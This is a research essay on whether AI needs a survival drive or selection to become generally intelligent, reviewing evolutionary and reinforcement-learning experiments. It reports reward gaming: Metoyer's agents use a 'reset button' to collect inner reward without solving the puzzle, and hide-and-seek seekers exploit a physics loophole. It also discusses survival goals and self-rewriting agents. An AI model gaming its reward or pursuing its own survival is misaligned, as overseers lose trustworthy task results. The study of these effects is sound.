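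An engineer using a reward writes the objective down as a number, whereas one using selection writes rules for dying and copying, and the objective follows from them. Selection has the advantage that nobody needs to measure success. The reward in Abrantes and colleagues' worlds requires checking every living agent's genes at every step, which they admit is possible only in a simulation. Natural selection doesn't require this. That is a reason to use selection where measurement is impossible, but an engineer running a simulation can measure anything in it.

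Reinforcement learning can also learn more from each trial than selection can. Suppose a network balances its pole well for 96 steps, pushes the wrong way on the 97th, and the pole falls on the 100th. Selection responds only to how many copies the network left, which depends partly on luck, so it can't use the fact that the first 96 pushes were fine. A reinforcement learner can estimate from each position how much longer the pole will stay up. If the estimate drops after the 97th push, the learner can make that push less likely in similar positions. Abrantes and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to be more efficient mainly because evolutionary methods throw away the record of what an agent saw and did during its life.

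*Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* argued that a single agent can't learn from a reward for being alive, because it has never been dead. A simulator removes this obstacle. The training program continues after the pole falls, records what led up to the fall and starts another attempt, so one learner can go through thousands of "deaths". The argument still applies to an agent that has only one body and no simulator to practise in, such as a robot exploring a cliff.

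Even in simple worlds, reward and selection don't match perfectly. A reward learner normally maximises an average, and a strategy with a high average can still wipe out a lineage. Suppose that in each generation a family either triples or dies out completely, with equal chances. On average it grows by half every generation, but its chance of lasting ten generations is 1 in 1,024. A cautious family that grows by 10% every generation will almost certainly outlast it. Abrantes and colleagues suggest rewarding the logarithm of the family's growth, which makes extinction infinitely bad, but they left this for future work. If it works, it will produce a reward that more closely matches what selection favours.

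### When agents change one another's world

The equivalence also assumes that an agent's lifespan depends only on its own policy, as it does in CartPole. When a population shares food, an agent's lifespan also depends on which other agents are present and how earlier generations changed the environment. A reward of 1 per step is still easy to give, but the policy that earns the most is no longer fixed.

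*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025) studied such populations without any reward, with more than 60,000 agents in the largest runs. Each agent has its own small neural network, which doesn't change during its life, and its children inherit mutated copies. Agents need water, energy and "biomass", a material that every body requires. The total amount of biomass is fixed. An agent has to collect enough extra biomass to make a child, and when it dies, its biomass returns to the ground where it stood.

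On a map with a beach, this rule could drive the agents to extinction. Those that started on dry land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally an agent wandered ashore, couldn't find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on the sand. In one typical run, nearly all the biomass had moved to land by step 125,000. Too little remained in the water to build new bodies, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

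Agents with a compass began the same way. But around step 150,000, some started walking inland to eat the remains of their predecessors and then returning to drink. By step 200,000 these "miners" had cleared the beach, and the population stayed largely stable for the rest of the two million steps. Mining appeared in every compass run on maps of at least 256 by 256 cells, and less reliably on smaller ones.

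Mining would have been pointless at the start, when there was plenty to eat in the water. It became valuable because so many agents had failed. A trainer who reset the beach after every attempt would have removed the remains that made mining worthwhile. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, make this point about their simulation, in which thousands of agents eat plants that regrow faster near other plants. The population grew until it had almost stripped the map, which favoured agents that ate less greedily. When Hamon and colleagues tested 50 of the evolved agents alone, nine held back when food was plentiful and ate more readily when it was scarce. The agents' networks had a memory, so an agent could adjust its behaviour during its life even though its connections were fixed.

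Agents in such worlds can also evolve to help their relatives without a reward based on kinship. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024), an agent starts with 65 units of energy, loses 0.1 per step and another 1 whenever it acts, gains 20 from each plant, and dies if its energy drops below zero. It can't reproduce until it is 100 steps old, but if it acted at every step without eating, it would run out of energy after about 59 steps. An infant therefore has to save energy or get food from somewhere. Altruistic feeding evolved under these rules.

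These worlds are the best case for doing without a reward, because the problems change as the agents change, so no designer has to write new ones. They are also fragile. Hamon and colleagues had to tune their settings to get a stable world, and three of their five runs still collapsed. The evolved skills are modest: finding food, commuting to it, and sometimes killing a neighbour.

It is also hard to tell how much of the richness comes from selection. Bejjani and colleagues varied the size of the world and the agents' senses and found that both mattered, but didn't set out to compare selection with reward. An engineer could keep the shared beach, the lasting remains and the absence of resets, but train each agent by reinforcement learning on a reward of 1 per step. If those agents discovered mining sooner, it would suggest that the lasting, shared world matters more than the missing reward.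 If they never discovered it, that would be the first strong experimental evidence for the selection claim.

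## What goals selection builds into a learning agent

Selection shaped the beach miners' behaviour directly, without any learning by individuals. But the second step of the survival argument is that replicators that persist come to contain a goal of surviving, and the third is that this goal drives what they learn. To test these steps, we need agents that inherit something like a goal and then learn from it.

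Experiments with learning agents suggest that selection mostly builds in proxy goals. A proxy goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake because it was correlated with fitness in the past, as sweetness was with nourishing food. An agent with limited time and understanding often does better pursuing proxy goals than pursuing fitness itself.

### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback. Each agent inherited two small neural networks, which received the same information about its surroundings. The action network chose its moves, and the evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was. Only the action network changed during the agent's life.

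If the evaluation network's output rose after a move, the agent became more likely to make that move in similar situations, and if it fell, less likely. Suppose an agent steps towards a plant and its evaluation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent will then tend to approach plants, even without any outside reward. An agent whose evaluation network gave high numbers near carnivores would learn to approach them just as readily, and would probably die before it had many offspring. Selection therefore acts on the evaluation network by removing agents that learn harmful behaviour.

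Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning were more successful than those with only one of them. But they reported few of their settings and no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt their simulated world and ran each type of population 4,000 times in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Agents lived on a 100-by-100 grid, where they ate plants and corpses and could hide from carnivores in trees. They died if their energy or health reached zero. A run ended when every agent was dead, or after 2,000 steps.

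| Population | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Neither (fixed networks) | 905.4 |
| Random movement | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

About 12% of the populations with both evolution and learning were still alive at the limit, compared with 9% of those that only learned and 2% of those that only evolved. This agrees with the original finding, but most of the benefit came from learning. Learning alone raised average survival by 109 steps over the fixed networks, and adding inheritance raised it by only another 61. Evolution alone did worse than moving at random, perhaps because selection had little time to improve anything in 2,000 steps.

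Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also replaced both networks with short lists of rules that could change with experience. With learning alone, populations using these rules survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than populations using neural networks with both learning and evolution. In this world, the learner's design, chosen by people, mattered more than what the agents inherited.

The evaluation network also shows what sort of goal an agent can inherit. In the rebuilt world, its inputs describe the nearest things in each direction, the agent's own health and energy, and whether the agent is in a tree. The network has a single layer, so it can only compute a weighted sum of these inputs. It can make plants attractive and low energy unpleasant, but it can't represent a goal of being alive next year, because none of its inputs is about the future. Selection favoured populations that survived,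 but the goals it could shape were about plants, predators and energy.

### Why the best reward can differ from fitness

A more sophisticated agent could have fitness itself as its goal, and it might seem that selection should favour this. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, provide a way to check. They define the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest average fitness when an agent learns from it:

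*r*\* = argmaxᵣ 𝔼[*F*(*h*)]

Here *r* is a candidate reward, and *h* is the history of a whole life in which the agent learns from *r*. *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that life, such as the number of offspring. 𝔼 is the average over the worlds the agent might be born into and the lives it might lead there, and argmax picks the reward with the highest average fitness. If agents rewarded only for eating average three offspring and agents rewarded for both eating and exploring average five, the second reward is better, even though exploring produces no offspring by itself.

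The candidate rewards include one for fitness itself, such as 1 for each child, so the optimal reward is by definition at least as good as rewarding fitness. If another reward does better, selection will favour agents that care about something other than fitness.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues found a large difference in a grid world of nine squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent lives for 10,000 steps, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats.

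An agent that received a reward only for eating ate 1.1 worms on average. An agent that moved at random ate 60.5. With the best reward that Singh and colleagues found, the average was 408.7. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to novelty, which they defined as

novelty = 1 − 1/*c*

where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action after two steps earns 0.5, and repeating it after 100 steps earns 0.99.

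The agent rewarded only for eating failed because of how it planned. It learned a model of the world that made predictions from the current observation alone, so it expected food where it had found food before, even though the next worm could not be there. With no other reward, it got stuck. A reward for novelty did not correct the model, but it kept the agent moving into corridors it had not visited recently. An agent with a better memory would have needed that reward less.

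Lack of time can also make a proxy goal useful. In an experiment from Singh and colleagues' earlier paper, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. Only eating raises fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. With unlimited time, an agent rewarded only for eating could discover that it has to drink first. In a life of 75,000 steps, agents did better if they also disliked being thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, and every one that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be the right size, though, because agents that cared too much about thirst didn't eat often enough.

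Even play can be useful in this way. In another of their experiments, food appears inside boxes, but only in the second half of a life of 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 instead of −0.05 while it was opening a box. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already practised when the food arrived. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

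Singh and colleagues quote a related argument by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels: an agent that doesn't fully understand how the world works is fitter if it values the intermediate steps to having descendants, such as food and sex. Wanting as many descendants as possible would serve its fitness better only if it had that full understanding.

This is a problem for step 3 of the survival argument. A survival goal that drives learning has to be useful to an agent that doesn't yet know how the world works, which is the kind of agent that proxy goals help most. An agent that could use a survival goal alone to make good decisions about food, fire and strangers would already have much of the general intelligence that the goal is supposed to produce.

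These experiments show that a limited learner can benefit from rewards for things other than fitness, so natural selection could favor such rewards. They don't show that it would find the same ones. Singh and colleagues searched for rewards by scoring candidates, used food as the measure of fitness, and supplied the ingredients for the candidates, including novelty. Nothing could die in their worlds, and no candidate rewarded staying alive.

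### Hunger, fear and the wish to survive

A goal can guide learning only if the agent can tell whether it is making progress. A mouse can feel an empty stomach but not a fall in its expected number of descendants. Selection also can't favour a goal that no animal's brain can represent. Our ancestors had no concept of genes, so none could have gained an advantage by wanting to spread them.

Wanting to continue existing is less demanding, but it still requires a concept of oneself as something that could stop existing. Humans have this concept, and many people want to go on living for its own sake, so selection can lead to an explicit wish to survive. But our ancestors presumably learned from hunger, pain, fear and curiosity long before any of them could think about their own death. If so, the explicit wish can't have driven most of the learning that led to general intelligence.

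Proxy goals can also stop serving fitness, as when people with plenty to eat still crave sugar. Abrantes and colleagues point out that agents that evolve together change one another's environment, so an inner reward that once matched fitness can stop matching it.

A defender could reasonably call hunger, thirst and fear together a survival drive, since they keep an animal alive most of the time. That definition makes step 2 true of many animals, but it makes step 3 harder to defend. An agent motivated only by hunger, thirst and fear will see no reason to learn a skill, however useful for survival, unless it connects the skill with one of them. The definition also leaves unclear why anyone would need to breed replicators, because engineers can write a reward for relieving hunger themselves.

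### Rewards for keeping a body in balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is one method for writing such a reward. Homeostasis is how a body keeps conditions such as temperature within the range it needs. Singh and colleagues describe the psychologist Clark Hull's drive theory, in which bodily needs create drives and an animal learns to repeat whatever reduces them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014) gave this kind of idea a mathematical form. According to Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), they defined reward as the fulfilment of bodily needs and proved that seeking this reward is equivalent to seeking a stable body.

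In a simple version, the drive is the squared distance from a healthy state, and the reward is the amount by which the drive falls. If the healthy temperature is 37 °C, one degree of warming can be good or bad:

- From 35 °C to 36 °C, the reward is 2² − 1² = 3.
- From 37 °C to 38 °C, the reward is 0² − 1² = −1.

An agent can't increase its total reward by chilling itself and then warming up again. Cooling from 37 °C to 35 °C gives a reward of −4, and returning to 37 °C gives +4. If the agent values later rewards as much as earlier ones, its total reward depends only on where it starts and ends.

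This reward comes close to a survival drive, and an engineer can write it without any agents having to reproduce or die. But it isn't the same as wanting to survive, because the reward depends on the agent's temperature, and the agent would have no incentive to avoid a poison that killed it without changing anything in the formula.

The formula also gives an agent little reason to learn once it is warm, fed and watered. At that point it can only avoid losses, and if it already knows how to do that, a new skill does not increase its reward. The networks that survived in Pong by stalling similarly had little incentive to learn.

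Real animals don't behave like this, which is one reason most psychologists came to reject Hull's theory as a full account of motivation. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore unfamiliar places than eat, and they will cross electrified grids to explore. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution probably made exploration and play rewarding in themselves because they contributed to reproductive success. A drive to keep the body stable therefore seems to be only part of what selection built into animals, and perhaps not the part that contributes most to general intelligence.

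### Does reason depend on having a body to regulate?

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio gives bodily regulation a larger role. Ma and Narayanan summarise his somatic (bodily) marker theory as the view that rationality requires a body that regulates itself through homeostasis. If he is right, a machine without such a body lacks something that reasoning needs.

This view is appealing partly because prediction alone isn't enough for an agent to decide what to do. An agent could know for certain that one path leads to a river and another to a cliff, and still have no reason to prefer either. A body that needs water and can be damaged gives it a constant reason to prefer one, even when no one has set it a task.

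Ma and Narayanan agree that an agent needs some way to rank situations as better or worse, which prediction alone doesn't provide, but they deny that the ranking has to come from staying alive. They see survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a changing world, one that takes intelligence because it is so hard. In their view, another goal would work as well if both the goal and the digital environment in which the agent pursued it were complex enough. They think such a goal would probably combine several objectives. Even if every intelligent agent so far has been a living organism, they argue, it doesn't follow that an intelligent agent has to be one.

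Even if human reasoning depends on bodily regulation, that may be because evolution built our brains on top of older systems for running a body. A reasoner with a different history might get its preferences another way.

But Ma and Narayanan don't specify a goal that would replace survival. Such a goal would have to be more than difficult. It would also have to pose many kinds of problem, since Go is difficult and the programs that learned it are still narrow. Their reply shows that survival could in principle have substitutes, but not how hard it would be to build one.

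Damasio's view could also be partly right without supporting the selection claim. Perhaps every general intelligence must have several lasting, competing needs, but an engineer could supply these as homeostatic rewards or have a computer search for good ones.

### A search for useful drives

Metoyer ran such a search using MiniGrid, a set of small puzzles in which an agent moves between rooms, picks up objects and opens doors. Each candidate reward had four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, or opening or closing a door or box. The search chose three numbers for each need, twelve in all: how much the need mattered, how much one event relieved it, and how quickly it returned. Reducing a need earned an inner reward, which Metoyer added to the ordinary reward for solving the puzzle.

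Metoyer chose 120 candidates with CMA-ES, the evolutionary search that Abrantes and colleagues had used for comparison, and another 120 at random. He scored each by training new agents with it on two puzzles, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which both involve picking up a key and opening a door. He then retested the three best from each search and kept one. The final test added KeyCorridor, a puzzle that neither search had used. It has several closed doors, and the agent must find the key in a side room to open the locked one.

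Each score below is the average success rate over the whole of training, from 0 to 1, across 20 runs:

| Inner reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty only | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

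The rewards found by search helped a lot, including on the new puzzle. Agents with no inner reward almost never solved KeyCorridor, while those with the CMA-ES reward succeeded nearly half the time on average. As in Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents learned a task better when they were also rewarded for things other than the task.

The transfer was incomplete, however. Only 4 of the 20 CMA-ES runs reliably solved KeyCorridor by the end, compared with all 20 runs that used the hand-designed reward. For this puzzle, the hand-designed reward counted only picking up the key and opening the locked door, so it contained information the searches didn't have. The CMA-ES reward counted only the first door or box an agent opened or closed in each episode. Metoyer suggests that agents may have used up this reward before they reached the locked door, but he did not test this.

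Random search did about as well as CMA-ES on the two puzzles used in the searches. Metoyer thinks a good reward may depend mainly on four yes-or-no choices: whether to reward picking things up, whether to reward opening doors, and whether each of these needs should return after the agent has met it. A random candidate would get all four right about one time in 16, so 120 candidates would include seven or eight good ones. If that's correct, finding useful drives for these puzzles doesn't require evolution.

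### The reset button

Metoyer then gave new agents an action that the search had never included. This action set all four needs to zero at once, and the agent received the whole reduction in drive as reward. In the CMA-ES reward, every need started each episode at 0.5, and the initial drive was 0.64. That was the most inner reward an agent could earn in an episode, and the new action let the agent collect it all on the first step without touching a key or a door.

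On DoorKey, the average success rate fell from 0.829 without the reset action to 0.136 with it, as Metoyer had predicted before running the test. Agents with no inner reward did better, at 0.286, though that figure came from a separate set of runs. Yet the agents with the reset action earned slightly more inner reward than those without it, 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592.

Near the end of training, these agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among the seven actions. Their choices remained much closer to random than those of the other agents, probably because the needs no longer guided them towards the key and the door.

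The test covers one reward on one small puzzle, and the search selected candidates by score rather than survival. A defender could also object that no agent died from pressing the button. In nature, an animal that could feel full without eating would starve, and selection would remove the taste for the trick. This objection is fair for tricks that existed during selection, and Metoyer recommends including foreseeable ones in the search, but it doesn't apply to new ones. For example, animals that are short of nothing will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of their brains, as Singh and colleagues note, even though their ancestors never encountered electrodes.

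An explicit wish to survive might offer some protection here, but a wish to open the door might offer just as much. An agent with either goal would have a reason to leave the button alone if it understood that the button did not help achieve that goal.

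## Rich simulated worlds with and without survival

Metoyer's agents had several needs, but their world contained only a handful of doors, boxes and keys. The survival argument also requires a rich, long-lasting world, so a defender could say the agents learned little because their puzzles were small. But if the world matters that much, an agent in a rich world might become general whether or not it has to survive.

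Agents have to stay alive in some simulated worlds, such as Neural MMO and JaxLife. In others, such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek and DeepMind's XLand, they play games for points and cannot die. The broadest skills so far have come from XLand, though its agents had other advantages too.

### Foraging and fighting to stay alive

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built *Neural MMO* to reproduce on a small scale the arms race between organisms that compete for food. It is named after massively multiplayer online games, in which many players share one lasting world. Each agent starts with 32 units of food, 32 of water and 10 of health. It uses one unit each of food and water per step and loses health when either runs out, so an agent that never ate or drank would die after about 37 steps. Entering a forest tile provides five units of food but strips the tile, which takes 40 steps on average to regrow.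 Agents can also attack one another and take food and water from their victims.

Neural MMO trains its agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each step they stay alive. Future rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than a hundredth as much as the next one. The agents don't reproduce, so Neural MMO tests the effect of rewarding survival, mostly in the near term, rather than selection for survival.

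Suarez and colleagues trained agents in worlds with a maximum population of 16, 32, 64 or 128. More rivals make a world harder to live in, so comparing lifespans across experiments would have been misleading. They instead put agents from different experiments into the same world, where those from larger populations consistently did better. The larger populations also contained more separately trained networks, so the benefit could have come from the variety of rivals as well as their number. On a fixed map, agents in larger populations explored more, and separately trained populations settled in different regions.

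The reward for surviving was the same in every run, so it can't explain the differences in skill. Suarez and colleagues call survival "trivial with a single agent", because a lone agent has all the food to itself. A survival goal leads to skill only if the environment makes survival difficult.

Competition isn't enough either. Suarez and colleagues call it a "curriculum magnifier", meaning it multiplies the challenges a world already contains, and they point out that jungles produce more biodiversity than deserts. By the time of *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), the world also had trade, equipment and eight skills that agents could train, all added by people rather than invented by the agents.

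### Evolving among programmable robots

*JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used natural selection instead of a reward. Agents eat to gain energy, use it for every action, and need more as they age. An agent with enough energy can copy its neural network, with random changes, into a child. The child's network has a memory, but its connections stay fixed for life.

The world also contains robots, which agents can program by sending them messages. Robots need no energy and act several times for every turn an agent gets. Lu and colleagues designed some by hand to patrol an area, carry agents around or make land more fertile. They also proved that rows of robots could carry out any computation, given unlimited space, so agents could in principle build very complicated machines.

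The behaviours that evolved were much simpler. In a run with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents began to create diagonal bands of food-producing land and travel along them. Robots moved along the same bands and helped to make them fertile. Energy use rose sharply, then fell when the bands collapsed. The agents' actions also became more sensitive to messages, which suggests that they could influence one another, but not that the messages meant anything. Lu and colleagues describe these behaviours as rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication.

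Lu and colleagues then varied the number of agents to test the effect of more computation. With 32 agents, no meaningful patterns appeared. Larger populations produced large-scale patterns, but energy use per agent stayed roughly constant below 256 agents. With 256, energy use per agent rose and then crashed as the main food source ran out, and the agents hardly responded to messages. So complexity did not rise steadily with computation. Each run lasted only 65,536 steps on a single graphics processor, and they warn that results can vary wildly with the starting conditions.

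In JaxLife, as in Tierra, selection does not favour everything that the world makes possible. An agent could in principle program the robots to do mathematics, but it would leave no more offspring by doing so unless the mathematics helped it to get energy.

### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put a team of hiders and a team of seekers into a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders get 1 point if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers can't move and nobody scores. Agents get no points for touching objects, and a hider that is seen keeps playing.

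Through self-play, the teams arrived at six strategies in turn:

| Strategy | Team | Total games before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| Building forts from boxes | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to climb into forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Locking the ramps far away | Hiders | About 110 million |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | About 380 million |
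| Locking all the boxes first | Hiders | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. But the simulation let agents push themselves when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort.

As in Go, each side's progress made the game harder for the other. But here the kind of problem also changed, from running to building, climbing and guarding, because the world contained things to build with and climb on. When Baker and colleagues varied the layout less between games, fewer strategies appeared. This result, from a world without death, supports the view that richness matters.

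The skills were still narrow. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tests, and on three of them the agents did slightly better than agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek novelty. On a test of building a shelter around an object, the trained agents learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, even though hiders had built forts in millions of games. Baker and colleagues doubt that their world would produce a seventh strategy.

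### Training on billions of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated games automatically to get more breadth. Each task in their environment, XLand, combines a 3D landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A program builds goals such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or see an opponent" from simple relations. About 200 relations allow more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. A player gets 1 point for every step on which its goal is met, and a game lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes.

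Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so Stooke and colleagues filtered them. The agent and a player that moved at random each tried a task ten times before the agent trained on it. The task was used only if the random player did badly and the agent was likely to beat it but unlikely to score highly already. For example, the filter might accept a task if the agent beat the random player by more than 2 points every time but never scored above 450. As the agent improved, the filter rejected tasks that had become too easy and accepted harder ones. Without this filter, performance fell by about 65%.

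Stooke and colleagues also selected among agents by training several at once, replacing weaker ones with copies of stronger ones, and slightly changing the copies' training settings. Like AlphaGo Zero's contest between networks, this was not survival selection. Removing the selection reduced the best agent's performance by about 20%, so choosing suitable tasks seems to have mattered more.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, which Stooke and colleagues had kept out of training. The remaining tasks were impossible even for people, such as making an opponent pick something up. Earning some reward is a weak standard, since one point out of 900 counts, but the agent could also play recognisable games that it had never trained on, including capture the flag. In one test, it had to reach a high platform without a ramp, which it had never had to do in training. It threw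 objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may have thrown the objects out of a habit of moving things around when nothing else worked.

### Learning a new task in minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes AdA, a successor trained by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team. The new version of XLand had more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and added rules for how objects react with each other. For example, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA often had to discover these rules for itself. It got several attempts at each task and kept its memory between them, while the world was reset.

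During testing, the connections in AdA's network stayed fixed, so any improvement from one attempt to the next came from what it remembered. In Byrnes's terms, the outer algorithm had produced an inner algorithm that could learn, without anything having to survive. Extra attempts improved AdA's scores on more than 80% of 1,000 tasks held out from training. On 30 further tasks that people wrote by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the humans complained of lag.

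AdA did better on the test tasks after training on 25 billion tasks than after training on 200 million, and larger networks benefited more from the larger set. This is good evidence that richness can increase generality without survival, because the comparison varied the richness and neither version involved staying alive.

However, AdA's generality was limited to XLand. It always received a description of its goal, and the tests used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training. It failed a task that some humans solved. The task required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in XLand.

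### Which new problems are interesting?

XLand is large, but its generator can produce only the kinds of tasks its designers built it to produce. An open-ended process keeps producing new and more complex things without a fixed end point. Some researchers think open-endedness made evolution on Earth so productive, and that survival was only one way to achieve it.

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would start simple and learn how to produce general AI. They would need to learn the structure of the AI's network, learn its learning algorithm, and generate worlds for it to learn in. Clune considers generating worlds the hardest and least understood of the three. He thinks this approach is somewhat more likely to succeed first than assembling an AI from parts that people design, but he is very uncertain.

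Clune also calls it the only approach we can be certain works, because Darwinian evolution has already produced human minds. He is not making the selection claim, since he treats evolution as one example of an AI-generating algorithm rather than the only possible one. He hopes to find an abstraction of whatever made evolution succeed that needs less computation, and says that building such algorithms could teach us which conditions are necessary for intelligence. He doesn't assume that survival is one of them, though it might turn out to be.

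Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that general intelligence requires open-ended exploration, a never-ending search for new tasks at the edge of the system's ability, because a system eventually learns all it can from any fixed simulator or dataset. They count one system as more general than another if it performs acceptably on more tasks and at least matches the other on every task the other can do. A system that keeps becoming more general will eventually overtake any that stops. A digital assistant could explore in this way without needing to survive.

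An agent could keep mastering new tasks forever without becoming intelligent in any useful sense, for example by learning to stack ten blocks, then eleven, then twelve. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from. That is reasonable, but it means that people still decide what counts as progress.

Baker and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they rewarded agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for playing hide-and-seek. The agents moved boxes around a lot when novelty was measured only by the boxes' positions, but much less when it also included details such as rotation and speed, because these gave them many easier ways to produce something new. People had to choose which kinds of novelty counted. XLand's filter measures whether a task is learnable, but not whether it is worth learning. More recently,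 *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, OMNI and OMNI-EPIC, as pursuing "human-aligned interestingness", which explicitly makes human interest the standard.

With survival, an open-ended world doesn't need a judge to decide which problems matter, because a problem matters if solving it helps an agent live or leave copies. This may be the best reason to include survival in such a world. But survival is a poor way to pick out problems that require intelligence. In JaxLife, the problems that mattered were mostly about getting energy, and on Earth selection has mostly produced bacteria.

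### Agents that rewrite their own code

Several recent systems copy and change themselves, as replicators do, but people choose the tests used to judge the results. These systems are inspired by the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are rarely available in practice, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with experiments.

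The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round, it picks some of them as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system adds promising new agents to the archive and discards the others. Keeping many agents, instead of only the current best, lets the search return to an older design that might lead to better agents. People wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the agents can't edit them.

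A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). For example, an agent that passes 35% of the tests but whose descendants reach 55% would be a more promising ancestor than one that passes 40% but whose descendants reach only 42%. This resembles biological fitness, except that it depends on how well the descendants do on tests set by people, not on how many descendants there are.

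Other systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* calls these systems "fully open-ended" and reports gains across different domains. But the gains depend on tests that someone has to supply, and an agent can't make a poor test informative by rewriting everything else.

Like Avida, these systems combine self-copying with designed scores, though proponents of the survival argument tend to treat the two as alternatives. An agent's lineage can continue because its code does well on tests, even if the agent has no goal of staying in the archive. However, the agents rely on language models that people had already trained, so they aren't evidence that this process could produce general intelligence from scratch.

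### Why the comparison doesn't settle the question

The evidence so far supports the claim that general intelligence needs a rich world better than the claim that it needs a survival drive. The agents that could handle the most unfamiliar tasks were trained in XLand, where they did not have to survive. Agents that had to survive learned to forage, fight and grow food.

But these projects differ in much more than survival. AdA's network had 353 million parameters, compared with at most about 100,000 for those in Neural MMO. AdA trained for 100 billion steps with an advanced reinforcement learning method, while JaxLife relied on mutation and selection, which extract much less information from each life. JaxLife's agents might have done much better with as much computation as AdA.

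The researchers also measured different things. DeepMind tested its agents on tasks held out from training, but neither Suarez and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues gave theirs a comparable test. A JaxLife agent couldn't easily take AdA's test, because it has never received a description of a goal. Some of XLand's apparent advantage may come from training its agents for the kind of test they later took.

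Comparisons within a single study avoid most of these problems, but none of them varies survival while keeping the rest of the world the same, which would be necessary to find out what survival adds. Suarez and colleagues changed the number of rivals but kept the survival reward, and the Adaptive Agents Team changed the number of tasks without introducing survival.

### An experiment that could separate survival from richness

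An experiment could use two versions of a simulated world. The poor version is flat and contains a single kind of food. The rich version has varied terrain, many materials that combine according to hidden rules, and other agents to trade or fight with. Neither world is reset during the experiment, so that the effects of a long-lasting world aren't mistaken for the effects of needing to survive.

Half of the agents in each version need food and can die, and they receive 1 point for every step they live. The others can't die or weaken, and they receive points for something else, such as collecting materials. All the agents have the same senses, network, training method and number of training steps. The experimenters should try several of these other rewards, since any one might be unusually good or bad. They could also add a group that evolves by copying and mutation without any reward, which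 would test the selection claim separately from the effect of rewarding survival.

Afterwards, every agent gets the same short period of practice on each of 1,000 unfamiliar tasks, none of which involves staying alive. Suppose the average success rates are as follows:

| | Poor world | Rich world |
|---|---|---|
| No need to survive | 20% | 55% |
| Need to survive | 22% | 60% |

Here richness adds 35 to 38 percentage points and survival adds only 2 to 5. If the survival argument is right and agents need both, survival should add many points in the rich world and few in the poor one. For example, if the immortal agents in the rich world scored only 25%, survival would add 35 points there but still only 2 in the poor world. That result would be strong evidence for the argument, at least at the scale of the experiment.

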